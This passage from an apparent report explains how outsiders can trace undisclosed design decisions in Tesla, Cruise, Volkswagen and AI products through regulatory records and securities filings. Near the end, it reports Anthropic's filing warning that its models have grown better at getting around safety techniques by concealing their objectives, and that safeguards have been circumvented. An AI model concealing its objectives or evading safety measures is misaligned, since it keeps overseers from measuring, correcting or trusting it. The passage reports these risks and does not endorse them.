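In both reports, Tesla said it had verified that a driver-assistance system was engaged, and that the car was at 0 mph in a live traffic lane. The dead drivers' families might not have learned this from the news coverage. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that by November 18, Electrek's investigation had identified three more fatal crashes in which Tesla reported that a system was engaged.

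The matches do not explain why the two cars stopped. Tesla may have designed the system to stop the car if the driver did not respond to warnings, in which case stopping in a live lane would be a design decision. The software may instead have braked for an obstacle that was not there, which would be a malfunction, or the driver may have pressed the brake. Tesla's narratives might explain the stops, but the company withheld both.

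A match of this kind does not prove that the software was driving at the moment of impact. NHTSA counts a system as "engaged" if it was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before the crash, or even if the car rejected an attempt to turn it on. Because Tesla withholds the version, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. The method also depends on local reporters, so it works best for deaths and probably misses most crashes that caused only injuries.

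### The legal test for withholding information

The procedure for confidentiality claims is in Part 512 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company marks the text it wants NHTSA to withhold, and supplies a complete version and a public version. It must also send a certificate and a letter giving its reasons. NHTSA's chief counsel then decides whether to grant the request, and NHTSA warns that making one "does not ensure" that it will succeed.

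The decision depends largely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with some exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, when a company had to hand over information, courts generally let an agency withhold it only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

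The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much money individual shops received through food stamps. The Court ruled that the government could withhold the figures. It held that commercial information is confidential if the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

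The test for confidentiality depends on how the owner treats the information, so it favours companies that keep a lot secret. Tesla's habit of withholding every narrative helps support its claims, and the openness of GM and Ford does little to weaken them. The best evidence against a claim is that the company has already published the same information, for example in an executive's post about a crash.

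NHTSA told companies in its order that it would publish their answers in all but the three protected fields and was "providing no assurance to you to the contrary", and it cited *Argus Leader*. The agency presumably wanted to prevent companies from claiming later that it had given them an assurance of privacy.

Section 30167 of Title 49 lets the Secretary of Transportation release even confidential information after deciding that release is necessary to carry out the vehicle safety law's purpose of reducing crashes, injuries and deaths. NHTSA's chief counsel can also reject a company's confidentiality claim. NHTSA mentions neither power when it describes itself as "legally prohibited" from disclosing what companies claim as confidential. In an August 2025 memo, it cited section 30167 to explain why there was no public version of an answer from Tesla, although the same section allows the Secretary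 to release one.

NHTSA and the courts have refused some broad confidentiality claims. NHTSA decided in advance that most of the crash form cannot be confidential. In *Public Citizen v. Rubber Manufacturers Association* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected the tyre industry's argument that a statute exempted all early-warning data from the Freedom of Information Act. These refusals are of limited help to someone looking for design decisions, because neither concerned a company's explanation of how its software makes choices.

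### Tesla's reasons for confidentiality

Tesla's requests to NHTSA are public, and they are nearly identical. In its letter of November 21, 2025, about the audit of its late crash reports (AQ25002), Tesla gave four main reasons for withholding its answers:

1. Competitors could use the information to improve their own software and their methods of investigating incidents.
2. "Nefarious actors" could use it to smear Tesla's brand.
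3. NHTSA has a long history of treating this kind of information as confidential, and has given Tesla "at least some assurances" that it will do so.
4. The documents contain full VINs, which could identify people.

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the material confidential "in perpetuity", a phrase it also used in a file from a 2023 investigation. *Tesla Tells Feds To Stay Tight-Lipped On Robotaxi Safety Data* (Stumpf, 2025) quotes a letter about Tesla's robotaxi service that also contains the sentence about nefarious actors.

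A confidentiality claim isn't wrong just because its wording is standard, since lawyers reuse text that works. But the standard wording tells readers nothing about the particular documents. The short passage on competitive harm is worth reading because Tesla describes there what each submission would reveal.

| Letter | What Tesla wrote that the documents reveal |
|---|---|
| November 21, 2025, late crash reports (AQ25002) | How its cars operate and transmit data, which data points they capture, how it finds and investigates incidents, and how it assesses its data sources |
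| December 10, 2025, another investigation (PE25010) | Possibly how it examines incidents, learns from vehicle data and conducts customer service, and possibly details of a new feature |
| March 9, 2026, data on eight crashes | How its cars operate and transmit data, which data points they capture, and how it investigates incidents |

Only the AQ25002 letter mentions Tesla's assessment of its own data sources. Since the audit is about late reports, the answer probably covers how Tesla learns of crashes. That isn't much, but it suggests what to ask for in a records request.

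Tesla was also less certain in some letters than in others that its submissions contained sensitive information. It told NHTSA that its AQ25002 answer "reveals" sensitive details, but wrote in the PE25010 letter that the submission "may reveal" them and "may also include" information about a new feature. Tesla should know whether its own documents contain such information.

### The Cybercab audit

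The most extreme case is Tesla's response about the Cybercab, whose public version is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." On September 10, 2026, a week after opening investigation AQ26002, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car and required it to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) gives the original deadline as September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30.

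Bracketed redactions in a crash narrative at least show where text is missing, but readers can't tell from Tesla's Cybercab response how long the answers are or whether Tesla answered all 21 requests.

NHTSA's requests are more informative. One concerns a federal standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, although the Cybercab has no brake pedal. Others concern its mirrors, and turn signals that cancel when the driver turns the steering wheel back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. This may explain why NHTSA wrote in its opening summary that the cars lack "permanently attached" controls, since the qualifier would be unnecessary if they had never had any.

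If Tesla fitted pedals for the brake tests and then removed them, it may have broken a rule against disabling required safety equipment. Or Tesla may have decided that the foot-control requirement does not apply to a car without a driver. Either would be a design decision with a legal justification, and the public cannot tell which Tesla chose. NHTSA only asked about temporary controls, so its request does not show that Tesla used them.

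Tesla's usual reasons for claiming confidentiality apply better to some parts of its Cybercab audit response than to others, and it is hard to see how every sentence could qualify. Brake-test data and engineering drawings could help a competitor. An argument that a safety standard does not apply to the car is mostly a reading of public law, though another company building a car without pedals might want to copy it. Some of what Tesla told NHTSA must be visible to anyone who looks at a Cybercab in Austin.

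European regulators also keep such explanations secret. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved the supervised version of FSD in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

### How strong the companies' case is

The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strongest for detailed answers in investigations. A rival that had the thresholds and detection counts NHTSA requested in the visibility investigation could avoid a lot of expensive testing. Tesla would get nothing in return unless NHTSA was also investigating the rival and published the rival's answers. Stumpf, who criticised Tesla's secrecy about its robotaxis, accepted that the company "has a point" about its proprietary technology.

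Secrecy may also help the regulator. A company has to answer NHTSA's questions either way, but its engineers may give fuller and franker answers if they know that competitors and opposing lawyers will not read them.

Tesla's complaint about smears has some merit, because crash data can mislead people. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, and NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. Lambert accepts that Tesla's cars probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's, so Tesla's 85% share does not show that its system is more dangerous. But withholding the narratives makes this problem worse, because the public then has little except the counts to judge by.

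The privacy argument is also serious. Electrek's project shows that a city, a month and a car model can be enough to identify someone who died. This risk justifies removing identifying details, but not withholding an entire submission, as Tesla requested in its letters. NHTSA already removes part of each VIN from its crash data.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for crash narratives. Consumer Reports accepted in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that trade secrets may need protection, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". Other road users never agreed to take part in a test of Tesla's software. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota leave their narratives readable, which suggests that a company can describe a crash without revealing much confidential information.

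Consumer Reports' distinction between crash details and trade secrets is sensible, but it would help more with crashes than with design decisions. Competitors might want to know a threshold, so the regulator could reasonably withhold it even under a stricter policy. However, Tesla published the conditions for its rolling-stop feature, including the 5.6 mph limit, in a recall report. It was removing that feature, so competitors had little to gain. This suggests that a confidentiality claim should weaken as a design goes out of use, and that Tesla asks for too much when it requests secrecy "in perpetuity".

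### What an outsider can do

Tesla's confidentiality claims do not bind NHTSA's chief counsel or a court, so Stumpf overstated their effect in writing that they put Tesla's answers beyond the reach of even Freedom of Information Act requests. An outsider has several options, listed from fastest and cheapest to slowest and most expensive.

1. Read the questions. NHTSA often publishes these even when it withholds the answers. In August 2025 it posted an email asking about the size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin, along with a notice that Tesla's reply was confidential, as Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported.

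2. Read the confidentiality letter. Compare it with the company's other letters and ignore whatever they have in common. The remaining sentences may describe the documents. The subject line can help as well: in December 2025, Tesla requested confidentiality for data on "22 SGO Incidents", which shows how many reported crashes NHTSA had asked about.

3. Request a redacted version under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a claim that covers a whole file is worth testing. Ask as well for the chief counsel's decision on the claim, if there is one. It helps to request facts that would be of little use to a competitor. For the Cybercab, someone could ask which safety standards Tesla considered inapplicable, without asking for its test data. For FSD, they could ask when Tesla changed a threshold,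 without asking for the number.

4. Appeal if the agency refuses. The Act allows at least 90 days for this. A good appeal would identify anything in the withheld material that the company has already made public, and explain which parts the agency could separate. It could also ask the Department of Transportation to use its power under section 30167, although the Act does not oblige the department to do so.

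5. Sue in federal court. The judge considers the question afresh, and the agency has to justify withholding the record. This can take years. The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for withheld information about driver-assistance crashes, and in mid-2025 Tesla was still asking the court to keep it secret.

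## How to allow for design decisions that are never filed

A court can order NHTSA to release a record it has withheld, but not one that no company filed. Many design decisions probably never reach a regulator's files, so the lack of a recall report about a car's behaviour is weak evidence that nobody chose that behaviour. The regulator may decide the behaviour is too harmless to need a recall, or the company may change it with a software update without filing a report. A company may also file a report that leaves out the relevant fact, or lie when an authority asks directly about the decision.

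### Phantom braking: a risk too low for a recall

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The opening summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), reported 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. The agency closed the investigation without a recall on June 29, 2026, when it covered 695,000 cars, according to the closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

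In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it. The car stayed in its lane and did not stop, and the driver usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA had 1,182 complaints and counted 25,731 incidents from Tesla, but identified no collisions. It closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

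Those ranges run from gentle braking (losing 10 mph over three seconds, about 0.15 g) to nearly the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road (losing 20 mph in one second, about 0.9 g). NHTSA did not publish how common each extreme was. In its *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), it had asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 clips that an "Investigation #3", presumably one of Tesla's own, had classed as false slowdowns. Tesla asked for the marked parts of its final response to stay confidential.

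The closing summary still links the braking to a design decision. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras alone in mid-2021. The transition was already public, but a regulator that had seen Tesla's data was now connecting it with phantom braking. Musk had predicted the opposite effect, saying in May 2021 that dropping radar would address phantom braking (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. investigates 416,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking reports*).

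This does not show that removing radar caused the braking. NHTSA did not explain what "some behavior" meant, and it noted that complaints also coincided with a related recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

The summary also lists two firmware releases, from February and March 2022, in which Tesla changed programming that affects unexpected deceleration. NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla may have set the software to require stronger evidence of an obstacle before braking. Such a design decision might make the car slower to brake for lorries as well as for shadows. NHTSA (2022) had asked Tesla for every relevant hardware and software change, the reasons for each, and the speed and force thresholds for emergency braking, but did not include those details in the closing summary.

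Tesla did recall cars for a different false-braking problem, which was plainly a malfunction. On October 23, 2021, it released software version 2021.36.5.2 to FSD Beta testers. Tesla explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on recall 21V-846 that an inconsistency could make the software calculate negative speeds for other vehicles, which could set off false collision warnings and emergency braking. The same release gave drivers the profiles that included rolling stops, but Tesla filed nothing about those until the following January. One release is a small sample, but the difference is to be expected, because engineers who see a malfunction know that something is wrong, while behaviour they chose looks correct to them.

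### Emergency lights: an update without a recall

NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles when Tesla sent some cars an update in late September 2021. The update helped Autopilot detect emergency vehicles' flashing lights in the dark, alert the driver and change speed.

On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall if it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It added that the five-day deadline runs from when the company "knew or should have known" of the defect. This is stricter than counting from when the company decides it has a defect, because the company cannot postpone the deadline by avoiding that decision.

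NHTSA asked which incidents had motivated the update, and whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, for its "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so". Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, read the letter as a clear sign that the agency wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

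The dispute is over whether an update is a repair or an improvement. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot sends out software that makes it wait for ambulances. If the robots had been blocking ambulances and putting patients at risk, the company has repaired a defect and should file a report. If the robots were already safe and now give way sooner, the company has improved the product and doesn't have to file. The code could be identical in both cases. The company decides first which it is, and nobody might check that decision unless the regulator notices the update.

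Tesla's answer is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response. The memo has the same date as the October letter but does not identify the request Tesla was answering. It probably concerns that letter, but InsideEVs reported that Tesla also claimed confidentiality for its response to a separate letter from August. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it mentioned the October letter but not Tesla's reply.

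The December 2023 Autopilot recall, which ended the investigation's first phase, covered 2,031,220 cars and concerned how well Autopilot kept drivers attentive. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla left the cause field empty, wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, and did not mention the emergency-light update in the chronology. Outsiders still do not know whether Tesla regarded that update as a repair.

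NHTSA does not demand a recall for every update that follows an accident. In April 2026 it closed an investigation into "Actually Smart Summon", a feature that drives a parked Tesla to its owner. Electrek reported that the agency had documented 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but no injuries. Tesla had changed the feature in six over-the-air updates, which NHTSA considered adequate. Not requiring a recall is consistent with the 2021 letter, because the duty to recall applies only to an unreasonable risk. But because there was no recall, Tesla did not have to file a description of the defect or a chronology.

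### Cruise: a report without the decisive fact

On October 2, 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was then struck by a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi did not detect that she was trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet at around 7 mph as it pulled over, according to Engadget's *GM's Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*.

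Under the Standing General Order as it then stood, Cruise sent NHTSA one report within a day and another after ten days. Products Liability Law Reporter explains that neither disclosed the dragging. Cruise added it in an updated report the following month.

The first two reports left out the part of the story that contained the design decision, so nobody could have learned of it from them. A car that hits a person thrown into its path may have had no time to do anything else, but a car that then drives off is probably following some policy about what to do after a collision. Cruise wrote in its later recall report that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had tried to pull over instead of staying put. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door but dangerous if the car misjudges the collision.

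Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In the consent order with NHTSA, it stated that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four "to add necessary details" about the role or performance of the driving system. Cruise may therefore have described other crashes incompletely, besides the one in October.

In November 2024, Cruise also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal reported. Such an agreement suspends the charge while the company keeps to certain terms. Cruise was charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).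 That offence is part of general criminal law, so prosecutors can use it against some misleading reports that the vehicle safety law's narrower criminal provision does not cover.

The $2 million in penalties probably mattered less to Cruise than losing its business in California. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the state revoked its permit and the company temporarily stopped all operations. But this crash severely injured someone and drew the attention of several authorities. If a robotaxi had pulled over badly after a minor bump, probably nobody would have noticed a missing sentence in the report.

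### Volkswagen: hiding what the law asked for

American emissions law, unlike vehicle safety law, comes close to requiring a company to list its design decisions. Before selling a car, a manufacturer must apply for a certificate and describe every "auxiliary emission control device". The term covers any element of design that senses a condition, such as speed or temperature, and uses it to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. The manufacturer must also justify any device that makes the controls less effective.

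From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software it had not disclosed. The software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise an official laboratory test. The cars controlled their nitrogen oxide emissions properly during a test but emitted far more on the road.

The first public evidence came from people who were not looking for a cheat. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europe that diesel cars could meet the stricter American limits, including 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 put portable exhaust analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one of the Volkswagens from Los Angeles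 to Seattle and back.

| Car | Emissions on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on the hilly route |

The Jetta emitted about 2.5 grams per mile, 35 times the limit, but both Volkswagens met the standard in the California regulator's laboratory. The laboratory result made a broken exhaust system unlikely, and the BMW showed that a diesel could stay near the limit in ordinary driving. The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating, because the tests did not show why the Volkswagens behaved differently.

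Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. It later admitted in court that one of its updates from this period also made the cars better at recognising a test, although it had told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars. The California regulator tested recalled cars and still found high emissions. It then ran one part of the standard laboratory test repeatedly, and emissions rose as the test went on, which Volkswagen could not blame on unusual road conditions.

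The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and on September 3, 2015, the company admitted that it had installed the software. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation two weeks later. The violation involved about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

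Volkswagen hid the software despite the disclosure rule, and sold the cars for years before anyone caught it. But the rule made enforcement easier. Failing to describe the software was itself a violation, so regulators did not have to prove that the software had injured anyone.

### A worked example

These four cases suggest that an outsider can expect to find few undisclosed design decisions in recall reports. Suppose carmakers have made 100 undisclosed design decisions, 10 of which have contributed to a crash. The numbers in this table are invented.

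| What has to happen | Crash-related choices left | Other choices left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes a hidden choice | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| The company or NHTSA judges the risk unreasonable | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| The company files a recall report instead of only sending an update | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| The report includes the decisive fact | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The company has not lied about the choice | 2 | 2 | 4 |

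Only 4 of the 100 choices reach the reader, and half of those are crash-related, compared with a tenth of all 100. This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a sample makes it unrepresentative. Someone who studied only the recall reports would conclude that hidden choices are rare and often dangerous, when in this example they are common and mostly harmless.

An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a company has made no hidden choices. Suppose a company has made 10, and each independently has a 4% chance of appearing in a recall report. The chance that none appears is 0.96^10, or about 66%. If a reader initially thinks the company is equally likely to have made 10 hidden choices or none, an empty record should raise their confidence in "none" only from 50% to about 60%, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.66) is about 0.60.

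Better forms would only partly solve the problem. If every recall report had to state whether the company chose the behaviour, and every company answered truthfully, 12 of the 100 choices would become public. The other 88 would still be missing, mostly because nobody judged them dangerous enough to report. The real proportions could be very different, and nobody can measure them without a count of the choices that stayed hidden.

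### Checks that do not depend on a filing

**Controlled tests.** The Volkswagen tests worked because the researchers measured the same cars in two settings. A similar test of the delivery robot could place an approaching vehicle at different distances on a closed road and count how often the robot crosses on red. If it crossed in 0 of 20 trials with the vehicle at 35 metres and 19 of 20 at 45 metres, someone probably wrote a rule with a threshold of about 40 metres. If it crossed a little more often with each extra metre, learned behaviour would be more likely. Neither result would be conclusive, because training can produce a sharp threshold and unreliable sensors can blur a written one.

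Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition that links to three videos and alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The videos cannot show whether Tesla chose a speed tolerance, used a wrong map or built software that missed the signs. But the law requires NHTSA to grant or deny a petition within 120 days and to publish its reasons if it denies one, so even an unsuccessful petition can add to the public record.

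NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists all 1,182 owner complaints in the braking investigation by number, so readers can look each one up. The details that complaints share are more useful than the number of complaints. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on a fast road, which suggests the cameras were involved. The counts are less reliable, because publicity encourages people to complain and most owners never contact the regulator. Tesla's incident count was about 22 times NHTSA's. NHTSA's own figures also differ. It reported 354 complaints when it opened the investigation, but when it closed the investigation, it gave the number at opening as 314.

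An outsider can make the same drive before and after a software update and note the version each time. If a behaviour disappears from many cars at once and the release notes do not mention it, the company may have removed it on purpose, although retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. Owners usually cannot reinstall an earlier version, so old videos are worth keeping.

Comparing a product with similar ones from other manufacturers can reveal a design choice that seems inevitable when one looks at a single company. NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems during its investigation of driver attention. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and that adjusting it turned Autosteer off, while the rival systems tested paused their steering assistance and then resumed it. Autopilot could also keep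 controlling the speed after Autosteer had turned off, so a driver might not realise that the car had stopped steering. The investigation's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reports 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. Tesla did not describe this design in its recall report.

**Whistleblowers.** Tests and comparisons seldom reveal a company's reasons, but an employee may know them. In August 2015, about two weeks before Volkswagen's formal admission, one of its employees defied superiors' instructions and told the California regulator that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. NHTSA can pay whistleblowers from the vehicle industry 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported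 engine defects. A whistleblower may have a grievance or know only part of the story, so the account needs to be checked against dated documents and software versions.

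## How to search securities filings for the same decisions

A company that has not told a safety regulator about a design decision may still have had to disclose it to investors. Listed companies in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under laws meant to protect investors, and in these reports they do not have to consider what road users or chatbot users need to know.

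### What listed companies must file

| Filing | When it is due | Most useful parts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before the company first sells shares to the public | Risk factors and the description of the business |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Within 60 days of the end of the financial year, for the largest companies | The same, plus legal proceedings |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Within 40 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, for the largest companies | Changes to the risk factors, and legal proceedings |
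| Event report (Form 8-K) | Usually within four business days of an event on the SEC's list | The description of the event |

The SEC's list of events that companies must report includes bankruptcies, director departures and serious cyberattacks, but not safety recalls. A company may still choose to file an event report about a recall.

In the risk factors, a company warns of things that could reduce the value of its shares. The legal-proceedings part covers important lawsuits and government actions, and it sometimes confirms an investigation that no agency has announced. In its annual report for 2022, for example, Tesla disclosed that the Justice Department had requested documents about Autopilot and FSD. The disclosure did not describe how either system behaved.

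### Materiality

Most of these duties cover only "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied this test to buying and selling shares. It also said that whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both its probability and its size.

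Suppose the maker of the delivery robot thinks there is a 5% chance that a city will find out about the 40-metre rule and ban the robots, which would cost the maker $20 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. If the maker is a small listed company with a yearly profit of $10 million, that is 10% of its profit, and an investor would probably want to know. If the maker is one division of a group with a yearly profit of $10 billion, the same loss is 0.01% of profit, and the group could reasonably leave it out of its filings, even though pedestrians meet the same robots.

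Courts do not apply a fixed percentage, but the example shows why the size of the parent company matters so much. Alphabet and Amazon, which own Waymo and Zoox, earn nearly all their money elsewhere. A software recall done by over-the-air update also costs very little, even when it removes dangerous behaviour, whereas a carmaker that has to replace a million airbags must explain the cost to its shareholders.

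A company may also lawfully keep quiet about some material facts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders can sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. The robot's maker therefore does not break that part of the rule by writing nothing about red lights, but it may tell a half-truth if it says its robots recognise every pedestrian signal and leaves out that they sometimes cross on red. The law is stricter for registration statements, where investors can also sue if the company left out a material fact it was required to include.

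### How to run a paired search

In a paired search, the researcher starts with a decision whose dates are known from vehicle records, then looks for it in the company's securities filings from the same period. The SEC's full-text search is free and covers filings since 2001. The search must use the listed parent's name, which for Waymo is Alphabet.

| Decision | Dates in the vehicle records | Filings to open | Words to search for |
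|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stops | October 20, 2020 to January 27, 2022 | Tesla's annual reports for 2020 and 2021, and its quarterly reports for 2021 | "rolling stop", "stop sign", "FSD", "recall" |
| Passing stopped school buses | August 20 to December 2025 | Alphabet's quarterly report for the third quarter of 2025, and its annual report for 2025 | "Waymo", "school bus", "recall", "NHTSA" |
| Cameras without radar | Mid-2021 | Tesla's annual reports for 2020 and 2021, and its quarterly report for the second quarter of 2021 | "radar", "camera", "vision" |

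Researchers should record the date of each filing and whether the company described the behaviour, mentioned only the recall, or gave a general warning that products may have defects. Only a description of the behaviour helps identify a design decision, and the date shows whether that description was new. Tesla's annual report for 2021 came out after its recall report on rolling stops, so even a full description there would not have been new.

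Alphabet had little financial reason to tell shareholders how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, since the recall was small and Waymo fixed the cars remotely. If Alphabet's reports do not mention the behaviour, that is no evidence about whether Waymo chose it. An omission from Tesla's reports would be slightly more informative, because FSD is central to what Tesla tells investors about its future.

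A reader can look for the removal of radar by comparing a company's reports from two consecutive years. Companies reuse much of their text each year, so a small edit can stand out. If a sentence lists radar among the sensors one year and omits it the next, the reader can infer approximately when the company made the decision, but not why.

The tense of each warning is also worth checking. Companies often write that something "may" happen, sometimes after it already has. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Such rulings give careful companies good reason to write that a problem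 "has occurred", a phrase that is easy to search for.

### From an earnings call to a safety investigation

Information can also pass from investors to the safety regulator. On an earnings call, a company's managers discuss the latest quarter with financial analysts. These calls are voluntary disclosures, but managers who mislead investors on them can be liable for fraud.

In its July 2026 letter about FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA asked about a "Direct Photon-Count Capability" that a Tesla representative had mentioned on the earnings call for the first quarter of 2025. The name suggests that the software works from the camera sensor's raw measurements of light instead of a finished picture, which might help it see through glare.

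NHTSA asked how far the technique reduces problems such as glare, which cars and versions of FSD use it, and which could use it but do not. For each crash under investigation, Tesla had to state whether the car had the technique and whether it would have helped. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had changed the threshold for warning drivers because of the technique.

Full answers could reveal several design decisions. For example, if older cars had hardware that could run the technique, somebody at Tesla must have decided whether and when those cars would get it. NHTSA also asked for internal communications that discussed the technique as a way to deal with "known or anticipated limitations". Tesla had an incentive to present the technique to investors as progress, while NHTSA was asking whether Tesla had developed it because it knew about a weakness.

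Tesla may have told NHTSA about the technique before the call, because it had been answering the agency's questions since late 2024. But the agency's letter cited the call as its public reference, and in another request the agency cited Tesla's December 2024 release notes in the same way. Anyone can read a transcript of an earnings call, pick out the improvements managers describe, and ask what each one was meant to fix. The July letter came more than a year after the call, so an outsider who did this in 2025 would have known of the technique well before it appeared in the public investigation file.

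### What SpaceX wrote about Grok

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed a public registration statement in May 2026. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a passage from it about xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX wrote that some modes are "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", and gave the image generator's "Spicy" mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode as examples.

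In a recall report, this passage would get the highest grade, stated design. It rules out the theory that Grok's rudeness in these modes is a malfunction, but the name "Unhinged" already suggested that the rudeness was deliberate. The passage gives no conditions comparable to the 5.6 mph limit in Tesla's recall report, such as which requests the "Spicy" mode should still refuse.

That omission matters because SpaceX also reported allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content representing children. Satter, Wang and Dastin quote SpaceX's warning that regulatory inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The last six words are the most informative because they disclose a loss of access that had already happened. They do not show whether the images resulted from limits that xAI chose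 or from a failure of those limits.

According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), the company also named the EU AI Act and the AI safety laws of California and New York as risks. Such a list helps identify other authorities that may hold records about the same product.

A company can amend a registration statement before it sells any shares. SpaceX warns on the cover of one such amendment, its *S-1/A*, that the information is incomplete and may change. Comparing the versions may show that the company added a condition or softened a claim, as with the two versions of Waymo's freeway recall.

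### What Anthropic wrote about Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its registration statement on October 26, 2026. The statement is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some of the warnings concern how the models behave. Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, also quotes the company's warning that Claude models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work".

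Concealing objectives is presumably learned behaviour, since no developer would want it, but Anthropic decided to keep using the models for safety research while aware of the problem. This resembles the decision to launch the delivery robots despite the test results, except that the quoted warnings contain no figure. Outsiders learn that Anthropic accepted some risk, but not how much concealment it would tolerate before it stopped relying on a model.

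Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its admission that this had already happened was not news, because Anthropic had spent the previous three months publishing accounts of what its models had done.

| | Anthropic's posts, July 30 to October 9 | Passages that journalists quoted from the registration statement |
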